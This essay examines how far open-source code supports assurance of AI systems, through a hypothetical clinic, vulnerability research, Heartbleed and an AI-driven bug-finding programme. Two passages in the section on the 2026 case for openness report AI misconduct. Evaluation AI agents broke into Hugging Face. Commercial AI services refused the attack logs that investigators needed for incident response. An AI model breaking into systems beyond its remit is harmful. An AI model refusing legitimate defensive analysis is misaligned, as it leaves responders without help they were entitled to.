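# Open-source software and the assurance of AI systems

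## Assurance, the AI software stack and degrees of openness

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share. Commercial computing depends on it heavily. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the non-profit Linux Foundation cites estimates that between 76 and 99 per cent of commercial codebases contain open-source components. Developers of both open and closed AI models also use PyTorch, an open-source library, to train them.

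The traditional argument for open code is that outsiders can find its flaws and check its makers' promises. It is less clear how far this argument applies to an AI system, which combines ordinary code with a trained model. The core of the model is its weights, a very large file of numbers that training produced and no one wrote by hand. The argument applies fairly well to the code, with some gaps, and much less well to the weights.

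### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. It requires a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. The claim must be specific enough that it could be proved false, such as "the server accepts connections only from the office network" rather than "the server is secure". Evidence for the office-network claim might be the firewall's configuration file and the log of a failed connection from outside. The argument must show why this evidence is enough. It usually rests on assumptions that the evidence does not cover, in this case that the firewall loaded the file that someone read and that traffic has no other way in.

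Published source code is evidence about a running service, but a claim about the service follows from it only if a competent person has read the code, the program on the machine was built from that code, and no setting outside the code changes the result. Any of these conditions can fail even when the source is public.

Security claims and claims about behaviour need different evidence. A security claim concerns what the software permits: which data can leave a machine, who can alter a file, what an attacker can reach. A claim about behaviour concerns what a model will do with the inputs it receives, including inputs that nobody thought to test. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes an incident of each kind. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the release process of LiteLLM, an open-source package that passes requests on to AI models, and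 published a version that stole cloud credentials and access keys. The attack did not require any model to misbehave. In the other incident, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months on one widely cited benchmark. The model offered under that name had changed, without any security breach.

### A clinic and its five claims

A hypothetical clinic wants an assistant that drafts letters to patients and to their other doctors. It uses an open-source agent harness (the program that builds the model's input and carries out the actions the model requests) and an open-source inference server (the program that loads the model's weights and computes its answers). It downloads a model and runs everything on machines rented from a cloud provider. When a doctor asks for a letter, the harness fetches the patient's record, sends it to the model with the clinic's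 instructions, and files the draft for approval.

Before real patient records go into this assistant, the clinic's management wants assurance of five claims:

1. The software has no easily found vulnerabilities, that is, flaws that an attacker can use.
2. The running software is the published software.
3. Patient data cannot leave for unapproved addresses, whatever the model outputs.
4. The model that answers is the one the clinic tested.
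5. The model has no concealed or unacceptable behaviour.

No amount of searching proves that a large program has no flaws, so the first claim sets a standard of effort: a capable attacker who looks for a reasonable time should find nothing. The claim about patient data is a security claim because of its last four words. It has to hold even if the model tries to send a record to a stranger, so its evidence has to come from the software and the network, not from the model's good conduct. Evidence from the software and the network is not enough for the claim about concealed behaviour. Two of the five are claims of identity, meaning that one thing is the same as another, and they can be true even if neither thing is any good.

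### The layers of the stack

The AI software stack is all the ordinary code around a model. Cesarano and Monperrus divide it into four layers. Three cover the stages from raw data to a model's daily use, and the fourth lies beneath the others.

The data layer collects raw material, cleans it, removes duplicates, attaches labels and splits text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A small change to a setting, such as the retry rule in the program that fetches documents, can alter the composition of a training set even if the sources and training code stay the same.

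The training layer turns data into weights. Frameworks such as PyTorch spread the computation over many GPUs, the processors that most large models run on. Other programs adapt the finished model to a task, compress it or merge it with other models. At the end of this stage, test code runs each candidate model on benchmark questions and hostile prompts, and the developer releases a candidate that meets the thresholds it has set.

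The integration and inference layer turns the model into a product. An inference server, such as vLLM, runs the model. The agent harness, according to the security news site The Hacker News, renders the context, executes actions, manages state and determines when a task is done. Filters check inputs and outputs and can block or rewrite an answer, so the assistant may behave quite differently from the model on its own. Operators often reduce the numerical precision of the weights to save memory. This is called quantization, and it can reduce accuracy even though the model's name stays the same. Even with identical weights, results can vary with how the server carries out the arithmetic.

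The layer underneath is what Cesarano and Monperrus call the cross-cutting substrate. It includes containers (which bundle a program with the libraries it needs), systems that build and deploy software, monitoring tools, the operating system and the GPU drivers. Firmware, the code built into the hardware, is lower still. Everything above the substrate depends on it, so an attacker who compromises a single shared component can reach data, training and live service together.

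Data collection and training happened long ago in someone else's data centre, and the clinic receives the result as a file. The clinic operates only the integration and inference layer and whatever part of the substrate the cloud provider lets it control.

### Symbolic and trained artifacts

Cesarano and Monperrus use "artifact" for any lasting object that this software produces or consumes, and they distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained ones. A symbolic artifact, such as a training script, a container image or a prompt template, specifies behaviour through explicit logic written by a person or a machine. People can work out what it does by reading it or by regenerating it from source. A trained artifact, such as a model's weights or a fine-tuned or quantized version of them, holds behaviour in numbers shaped by data and chance during training, and nobody can infer that behaviour from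 inspection alone. Engineers who compare two versions of the weights see billions of slightly different numbers, rather than the changed instruction they would see in a script.

The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, so "symbolic" is best understood as "readable in principle". Container images count as symbolic, yet Cesarano and Monperrus also describe them as opaque, because one image may stack several others and no single list covers all the contents. A prompt template is quick to read, but its effect depends on the model that receives it.

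The distinction still sorts the clinic's claims fairly well. Claims about vulnerabilities, the identity of the running software and leaks of patient data depend on the harness, server, operating system and network rules, which are symbolic. Claims about concealed behaviour depend on the weights. The claim that the model answering is the one that was tested depends on both. The clinic can establish that two files of weights are identical without understanding either, but it also has to know the settings under which the server runs them.

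Code that anyone can read in principle is much harder to read in practice at the scale of an AI software stack. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack with four layers. They used a large language model to help list candidate open-source projects for each job in those layers, such as scheduling training runs or storing finished models, and required it to supply references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, confirmed its use in production. Then they checked that every job had at least one project and fixed each project at a particular released version.

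That gave 48 projects containing 82.6 million lines of code, 51 million of them in the substrate. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are software packages that a program needs in order to run. Tracing these dependencies, and their own dependencies in turn, leads to 11,508 packages and another 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. For every line in a project that an operator chose, dependencies add nearly four that the operator did not choose. Reading all the code at one line a second, eight hours every day, would take a person about 37 years.

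Cesarano and Monperrus call their stack representative rather than exhaustive. It covers every stage from data collection to service, so the clinic, which trains nothing, would run much less software. But their figure also excludes the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, which they did not trace, and anything a program loads only at runtime, such as GPU drivers. The clinic's total might be several times smaller than theirs, but it would still be more than one person could read.

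### Degrees of openness

Ordinary code has few degrees of openness. Some companies let people read their source code but reserve the right to change or share it. Open-source licences grant those rights as well. The difference hardly affects someone who only wants to read the code. But if a reader finds a flaw, an open-source licence lets anyone publish a repaired version, while under the narrower terms everyone has to wait for the owner to fix it.

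Models need more distinctions. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, work with three components. Open weights means that anyone can download the model, run it and adapt it. Open data means that the developer publishes all or most of what went into training, at every stage, or at least identifies it precisely enough for others to reconstruct most of it. Open pipeline covers the rest of what one needs to understand how the model came about, at a minimum the code for processing data, training, evaluation and serving, with documentation. A model with all three is fully transparent. Their examples, as of October 2026, include the following:

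| Degree | What outsiders receive | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Answers through a product or programming interface | GPT-5 family, Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Open weights only | The weights | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Open weights and data | Weights and training data | Zamba2 |
| Open weights and pipeline | Weights and training code | ALIA (Spain) |
| Fully transparent | Weights, data and code | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

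Even models in the last row may not disclose everything. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 counts as fully transparent although the company withholds some data that it has no right to redistribute, and a developer may publish every training document even though a closed model wrote some of them. Outsiders also cannot check a model simply by repeating its training, because the process does not produce the same weights twice. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents an attempt to go one degree further with a model whose developers set out to release the entire pretraining computation in verifiable form, so that many outsiders can each check a part.

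Other scholars classify openness differently. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) summarise Irene Solaiman's scale of six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, programming interfaces, downloads and fully open. They stress the distinction between open models and open systems, since a product adds an interface, safeguards and infrastructure to the model, and each of these may be open or closed. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma examine eight components separately, including computing power, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model), operational records and the people involved. Examining components separately is more useful for assurance. The clinic's system, for example, cannot easily be classed as open or closed as a whole. Its harness and server are open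 source and the weights are available, but the training data may be secret, and hardly anyone outside sees the configuration.

Some layers usually stay closed even in a stack that its builders call open. NVIDIA has long shipped cuBLAS and cuDNN, libraries that do much of the heavy arithmetic on its GPUs, in compiled form without source code. In 2022 it published the source of its driver modules for the Linux kernel, but not that of the firmware on the card. Most other firmware in a rented server is also proprietary. Code at these layers can affect how a model behaves. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a driver update which changes floating-point arithmetic can alter both training and a finished model's outputs.

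Deployment settings stay closed for another reason: they belong to the operator and often contain addresses and credentials. They can matter more than the code. An operator can edit a routing rule to send a user's requests to a different version of the model without changing the source code or the weights. Operators can publish at least some of these settings. According to GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), the software company publishes both the source code of the service that connects its products to AI models and the workflow configurations of the agents that run on it.

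### The case for openness in 2026

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that NVIDIA and its partners launched on 27 July 2026, makes the most ambitious current case for openness. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes an AI agent as a system of models, harnesses and guardrails. It says that the agent's safety depends on the whole system, including identity, permissions, logs and evaluation, and not just on whether the weights are open. It argues that if these parts are open, many defenders can inspect, test and improve them, as they have done with open-source software, and a few closed suppliers are no longer single points of failure. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists seven layers, from the model down to hardware identity and protected keys, and calls for the elements of the full system to be "just as open, testable, and auditable"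 as the model. The seven layers do not include training data or the GPU libraries.

The strongest form of the claim is that openness is nearly a precondition of trust, but that other work is also needed. The Linux Foundation, a founding member, concedes that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and also asks for rigorous testing, strong safeguards and human oversight.

The Alliance cites the record of open-source software and one recent event as evidence. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. Commercial AI services refused to process the attack commands that the company's investigators needed to analyse, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. NVIDIA credits this with helping to contain the intrusion. The Hacker News interprets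 the disclosures more narrowly, saying that the open model helped to reconstruct the attack and supported the response, but that nothing shows it detected or stopped anything by itself. The narrower interpretation is safer. The episode is a good reason to have a model that can be run without a supplier's permission, but it has little bearing on whether a system with published code deserves more confidence.

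The Alliance began with 37 members, including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and SpaceXAI. By October it had more than 100, including Amazon, Mistral and the vLLM project. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still missing, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) noted. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had signed an industry letter in favour of open-weight models days before the launch, while Anthropic had not. Meta was also a signatory, so hostility to open weights does not explain all four absences. When a journalist asked why OpenAI had stayed out, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, replied that a number of big companies had not signed and that hundreds of others were waiting for approval. He also said that NVIDIA wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington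 about regulating AI, which is relevant context for the Alliance's appeals to policymakers.

The coalition's launch materials contained no charter, governing board or delivery schedule, so it was unclear at first what members owed one another. In September the coalition moved to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the move, having been troubled that one company largely directed the group. Some practitioners doubt the coalition's premise. Gene Moody of the security company Action1, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, objects that anyone who runs an open model in isolation can modify or remove its safety controls, as with any other software. This matters for the clinic's patients because the openness that allows the assistant to be inspected also allows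 the clinic to change it.

Zingg and colleagues take the opposing view that the analogy with open-source software fails for a language model as a whole. They argue that outsiders cannot verify that the published weights came from the published data and code, and that openness can favour attackers as long as nobody has a cheap and robust way to repair a model. They accept that the argument for open source may still hold for the individual pieces of code. On either view, the clinic has something to gain from an open harness and an open server, and the disagreement is about how much it gains from an open model.

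## How public inspection finds flaws, and how often anyone looks

The clinic's first claim is that its software has no easily found vulnerabilities. Its agent harness and inference server are open source, so anyone may search them for flaws. For publication to lead to a fix, someone qualified must read the code or run tools on it, recognise the flaw, and report it to someone who can repair it, rather than keep it secret, sell it or use it. An open-source licence permits this work but does not ensure that anyone has the time, skill and motive to do it.

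### Linus's law

The belief that public code attracts this inspection more or less by itself goes back to Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Its best-known sentence is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which Raymond named Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond also gives a more careful version, in which enough people test a program and help develop it that, for almost every problem, someone will quickly work out what is wrong and someone, perhaps a different person, will find the repair obvious. Torvalds thought that finding the problem was the harder part.

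The careful version differs from the slogan in ways that matter here. A post on a Microsoft blog points out that the careful version does not mention reading code and is not limited to open source. The careful version also assumes that changes to a program do not create new problems faster than people solve the old ones.

In a chapter he added in 2000, Raymond explained why having more people look for bugs should help. A subtle bug can produce different symptoms on different machines, and there may be several routes from the symptoms to the cause, some much easier to follow than others. Each tester explores a partly random portion of what the program can do. A few experts working one after another may start with a hard route, whereas someone in a large group will probably find the easy one. Raymond thought skill and familiarity with the code mattered more for simple bugs, and the number of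 people mattered more for complex ones.

Access to the source code also makes bug reports more useful, because users can point to a line of code instead of only describing what went wrong on the screen. Much of this advantage disappears with open-weight models. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) observes that outsiders can test such a model widely, but without the training data they can do little more than guess why it has a particular fault.

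The law therefore assumes that many people, with different approaches, actually examine the program. Linux, Raymond's example, had such people, who had selected themselves by being interested enough to use the software, learn how it worked and attempt repairs. Raymond also wrote that a typical open-source project has one to three core developers, along with testers and contributors who often number in the hundreds. A small package deep in the clinic's stack may have only the core developers.

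Vulnerabilities are also harder to notice than ordinary bugs. An ordinary bug disrupts someone's work, which gives that person a reason to look for the cause, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker sends an input that no honest user would send. Thousands of people can use the program every day without testing for it, so someone has to look for it deliberately.

### The arithmetic of many readers

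Suppose that each of *n* readers has the same probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that one reader's success or failure has no bearing on another's. One reader misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one reader finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reader independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw (*p* = 0.05) and 30 people read the code (*n* = 30), the probability that at least one of them finds it is 79 per cent. Linus's law is appealing because a group can be fairly good at finding flaws even when each reader is poor at it. But *n* counts only the people who read that part of the code, not everyone who could have. With three readers, the probability is 14 per cent.

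The formula also holds only if readers find flaws independently. But programmers learn from the same courses, use the same tools and overlook the same things. Suppose 40 per cent of the flaws are ones that no reader can recognise, and a reader still finds 5 per cent of all flaws on average. The probability that a reader finds a given recognisable flaw is then 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.083. Thirty readers will find about 93 per cent of the recognisable flaws, but only 56 per cent of all flaws.

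| Readers | Flaws found if all are equally hard and readers are independent | Flaws found if no reader recognises 40% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 30 | 79% | 56% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The two columns are almost the same when there are few readers, so a project's maintainers cannot tell from early results which situation they are in. The columns diverge as the number of readers grows, and the right-hand figure never exceeds 60 per cent, however many readers of the same kind are added.

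The clinic's claim also covers every easily found flaw in the program, not just one. If a program has seven such flaws and thirty readers together have a 79 per cent chance of finding each, they have only about an 18 per cent chance of finding all seven, assuming that the flaws are independent too.

### Experiments and surveys

These probabilities are invented for illustration. The cleanest way to get evidence about real reviewers is to pay people to read code, which removes the doubt about whether anyone looked. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types: cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser; cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request; and SQL injection, in which a database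 executes an attacker's input as a command.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, and maintainers have to spend time on every false report. The experiment covered only one small program. It also measured individuals, so a group that pooled its reports might have done much better. A research paper that HackerNoon reposted discusses the experiment alongside later work on review comments in open-source projects. It reports that reviewers can identify certain problems, such as cross-site scripting, but are not very effective at finding security issues overall.

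Reviewers may miss a flaw because they are not thinking about security, or because they cannot recognise the flaw when they see it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) found evidence of inattention in a survey of about 180 developers, 105 of whom said they worked on security-sensitive software. When the developers were asked what they looked for in a code review, nine mentioned security. Once the questionnaire had mentioned it, 111 said they always considered it. Some of them were probably giving the answer they thought they should.

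A warning can correct inattention, but not a lack of skill. In an experiment with a flaw in how a program checks its input, many developers who had missed the flaw found it once the researchers told them it was there. Another 60 could not find it even then. For them, the flaw was like the unrecognisable 40 per cent in the example above.

Formal rules do not remove the problem either. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) began their study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, by observing that many open-source projects require review of every change and still release many vulnerabilities.

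### Files that many developers change

If code is safer when more people look at it, we might expect files that many developers have worked on to contain fewer vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested this idea against the opposite one, that too many developers make a program less secure, using the version history of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) extended the work with later vulnerability reports and two more open-source projects, the PHP programming language and the network analyser Wireshark.

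In the extended kernel data, 557 developers had changed 10,454 files during 16 months of development. After release, 284 of those files turned out to contain a vulnerability. An average of 5.0 developers had changed each vulnerable file, compared with 2.2 for the rest. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4 per cent were vulnerable, compared with about 3 per cent of the others. In the other two projects, more developers had also changed the vulnerable files, with averages of 6 compared with 1 for the rest in PHP, and 6 compared with 3 in Wireshark.

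These figures are not enough to overturn Linus's law. The vulnerable files had also been changed far more often, 14.2 times on average against 4.0, and every change is an opportunity for a mistake. Central, complicated files attract many developers and many errors, whether or not the developers cause the errors. The version history records who changed a file but not who only read it. The analysis also covers only known vulnerabilities, and people may have searched the busiest files harder. The 44.4 per cent figure represents about 27 vulnerable files out of roughly 60, and more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable files had fewer than nine developers. The data do count against the idea that having many developers is enough to make a file safe.

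Records from the Chromium browser project are more relevant because they include reviewers. They cover 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files reviewed by more developers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjusting for file size, perhaps because the project sends its riskiest files to more reviewers. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed a vulnerability. In the formula, relevant experience appears to raise *p*, which may help more than increasing *n*.

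### How long vulnerabilities survive

The age of a vulnerability when it is found or fixed is a rough measure of how well the whole process works, from publication to report. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, cites a finding by Ozment and Schechter that vulnerabilities in the original code of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) reports a median of 4.18 years for three open-source encryption libraries, OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla NSS. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) puts the time to detection at about four years. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports averages from 847 to 1,473 days, or roughly two to four years, across several package ecosystems, the public collections from which programmers download dependencies.

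The most recent figure comes from Qu (2026), who analysed 125,000 Linux kernel bugs in a post on the company Pebblebed's blog and found that they stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted more than twice as long. According to Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, the person who introduced a bug also fixed it in 29.7 per cent of cases. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and it uses "bugs" and "vulnerabilities" interchangeably, although many bugs are of no use to an attacker.

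These figures agree less closely than they seem to, because each uses its own definition. *Open Source, Open Threats?* counts from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the first repaired one, so its averages include repair time. GitHub's estimate is probably too long, because security notices often say that a flaw affects "version X and earlier", and GitHub counted all the earlier versions even if the flaw was much more recent. Every figure also leaves out flaws nobody has found yet, which is why *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* treats its own as a lower bound.

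Even so, they give a rough idea of how likely a flaw is to be found. If that chance is the same every year, a median of 4.18 years means a chance of about 15 per cent a year. Three readers a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, would produce about the same rate. OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS are among the most security-critical open-source libraries, so obscure packages probably receive no more attention.

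None of these figures has a counterpart for closed code, so long lifetimes do not prove that open code is worse. *Open Source, Open Threats?* reports that vulnerabilities are persisting longer even as communities grow. This does not prove that inspection is getting worse, because better searching could also raise the average by finding old flaws that would otherwise have stayed out of the statistics.

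### Open and closed software compared

Schryen directly compared 17 widely used software packages, eight open-source and nine closed-source. He grouped them by function, putting Firefox with Internet Explorer and the Apache web server with Microsoft's, and examined the vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for each.

The median severity of vulnerabilities was typically 5.7 out of 10 for open packages and 6.8 for closed ones. The share of highly severe vulnerabilities was typically 30 per cent for open packages and 46 per cent for closed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). Open packages also typically had a lower share of unrepaired vulnerabilities, at 17.6 per cent against 30.4 per cent, but this share varied enormously among closed vendors. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code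 is open. With only 17 packages, his tests could detect only large differences. The severity figures slightly favour open software, but the study neither establishes an advantage nor rules one out.

In 12 of his 17 packages, people reported new vulnerabilities at a steady rate throughout the study. If the many eyes of Linus's law were using up a limited supply of flaws, the rate should have fallen. Open and closed packages did not differ in this respect.

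Counts of reported vulnerabilities do not consistently favour open-source or closed software. Firefox 2, which is open source, had 167, while Internet Explorer 7, released the same month, had 74. Microsoft Office 2003 had 99, while the open-source OpenOffice 2 had 19. A count depends on the number of flaws in a program, but also on the program's size, how many people search it and whether its maker publishes the flaws its own staff find. If searchers find 5 per cent of the flaws in a program with 1,000 and half of those in a program with 100, both programs have 50 reported vulnerabilities, although the second is far safer.

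Counts have become even harder to interpret since Schryen's study. Moshe Bar, the head of Codenotary, which sells security software, noted in FOSS Force in October 2026 that submissions to the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. He attributes part of the growth to AI tools that find years-old flaws. Proprietary products also contain a great deal of open-source code, so a flaw in one library can appear on both sides of the comparison. Bar gives the example of Oracle's July 2026 update, which contained 1,448 security patches, a count that included flaws in other suppliers' components as well as in Oracle's own products.

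### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections for a large part of the web. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. The flaw was in the code for "heartbeat" messages, which one computer sends to check that the other is still connected. The sender includes a short piece of data and states its length, and the receiver sends the data back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords and the server's private encryption key.

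The missing check was simple, and the faulty code had been in public releases for about two years. Many organisations depended on the library, but using it did not expose the flaw because connections worked normally. Haese and Peukert, writing in ProMarket, see the episode as a sign that critical open-source projects can be fragile and short of resources. At a conference in February 2015, Jim Zemlin, executive director of the Linux Foundation, said of the damaging flaws in open code, "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, 2015).

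Zemlin's answer defends Linus's law but makes it less useful. If every missed flaw shows only that too few people looked, the law cannot be wrong, but the clinic cannot use it to judge whether enough people have looked at a given program. More encouragingly, two groups of professional security engineers, one at Google and one at the Finnish company Codenomicon, found Heartbleed independently of each other.

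### Paid review and automated tools

This is also the main reply to the evidence above. Openness can help even if no volunteers read the code and the average user never opens a source file, because anyone can run tools on the code or pay for a review without the maker's permission.

Some of these tools also help with flaws that readers fail to recognise. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. According to FOSS Force, Google used a language model to write additional test programs for 272 projects, which reached more than 370,000 further lines of code and uncovered 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL and may have been there for about two decades. If so, it went unnoticed even in the years after Heartbleed, when OpenSSL was getting more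 attention.

Static analysis, which searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it, benefits most from publication because it needs the source. On an open-source medical records system, it found more vulnerabilities than any of three other techniques, two of which were manual attacks on the running program.

Companies that depend on open code sometimes pay for this work on a large scale. Haese and Peukert report that after Microsoft adopted Chromium as the basis of its Edge browser, many new contributors joined the project, and both reported vulnerabilities and repairs rose sharply. They also examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that outside contributions increased after a company began to take part, and stayed higher over the following year. However, a contribution is not a security review, and companies may prefer to join projects that are already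 growing. The Chromium example is more relevant to detecting flaws, but it concerns one of the most heavily used programs in the world.

The makers of closed software can pay for review and fuzzing too. Microsoft searches the Windows source with its own AI system. Openness changes who can order the work and who can check it. A customer of a closed product has to rely on the maker's account or negotiate for access. With open software, the clinic can hire its own reviewer, and another hospital can hire a second one to see whether the first missed anything. Evidence from someone other than the maker carries particular weight in assurance, but openness produces none until somebody does the review.

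### What the clinic can claim

The first claim covers only flaws that a capable attacker would find in a reasonable time, which makes it easier to support. A competent reviewer should have a good chance of finding those flaws too. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, the probability that at least one finds it is 83 per cent with five independent reviewers and 97 per cent with ten. At that rate, five or ten reviewers are enough, provided they read the relevant code.

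The clinic should therefore ask for inspection records that show who reviewed the harness and the server, which version and parts they covered, what tools they ran and what they found. A recent review by people with security experience, together with fuzzing of the code that handles outside input, is good evidence about the security of the version they examined. Popularity is much weaker evidence, as OpenSSL's history shows. A lack of reported vulnerabilities can also mislead, since a small package with none may be sound or may never have been reviewed.

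The dependencies are the hardest part to inspect, because the clinic cannot pay people to read millions of lines of code that it did not choose. It can run static analysis over all of them and save human reviewers for the components that handle patient records or accept data from outside. For the remaining packages, it would have evidence only from automated tools, and it should state that limit in its claim.

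## Repairing what is found, and what attackers gain from open code

Finding a flaw in the clinic's inference server makes patients safer only after someone repairs the code and the clinic installs the repaired version. In 2026, AI systems made it so easy to search code for flaws that repair became the slow part. Attackers can search public code too, so the value of openness depends partly on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

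### From a finding to an installed fix

Repair begins with triage, in which someone reproduces the problem and decides whether it is real and how serious it is. The finder then reports it privately to the project's maintainers, because a public report would also inform attackers. The maintainers write and test a fix and publish it in a new release, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. A confirmed vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, its identifier in the main public catalogue.

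The person who finds a vulnerability and the software's maintainers normally keep the details secret for a time, called an embargo. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's search for vulnerabilities, the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update.

The process can work well. In autumn 2026 someone reported a serious flaw in curl, a data-transfer tool whose library runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. The maintainers brought their next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, withheld the details until then, and arranged to warn Linux distributors and paying customers beforehand (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

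Other projects are less organised. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) found that some maintainers still accepted vulnerability reports in public, or ignored them altogether, even after their own projects had had vulnerabilities. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects are now opening private channels and that researchers are using them at record scale.

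### Anthropic's search of open-source code

The largest public record of how findings move through these stages comes from Anthropic. The company has used its Claude models, including one called Mythos Preview, to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced as candidates | 37,966 |
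| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. The later rows are not all subsets of the rows above them, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and some maintainers had asked for every finding. "Patched" means a fix appeared after the report, though users may not have installed it.

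The 5,087 reports concern 680 projects, and maintainers have fixed the problems in about 12 per cent of the reports. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the totals at 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, or 6 per cent. Although the share of reports with a fix has since doubled, the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Many reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The first reason still partly applied in November, because most of the outstanding reports were recent. In September, VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 2,096 findings that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed.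 By 2 November there were 4,866.

Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. The average presumably leaves out the bugs still waiting for a patch, so it probably understates how long repairs take.

### What outsiders can check

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this true-positive rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach. The rate therefore measures how often the models correctly identified a flaw, not how many new and dangerous flaws they found.

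The difference was large when curl's maintainers assessed 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a related Anthropic service, which scans projects that sign up for it. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed patch that would have introduced the flaw it described. In total, 41 of the claims (91 per cent) identified a real problem, close to the firms' figure, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities. These results come from one project, which had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

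In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. He welcomed the findings but thought there was "something fishy about the data", and saw the company's refusal to release details as a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the totals.

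Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents. Any change to a document changes its hash, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding first and the finding itself when the embargo ends, so anyone can check that the two match and that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding in between. Readers can't use the ledger to confirm that a finding still under embargo is real, and it has entries for only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates.

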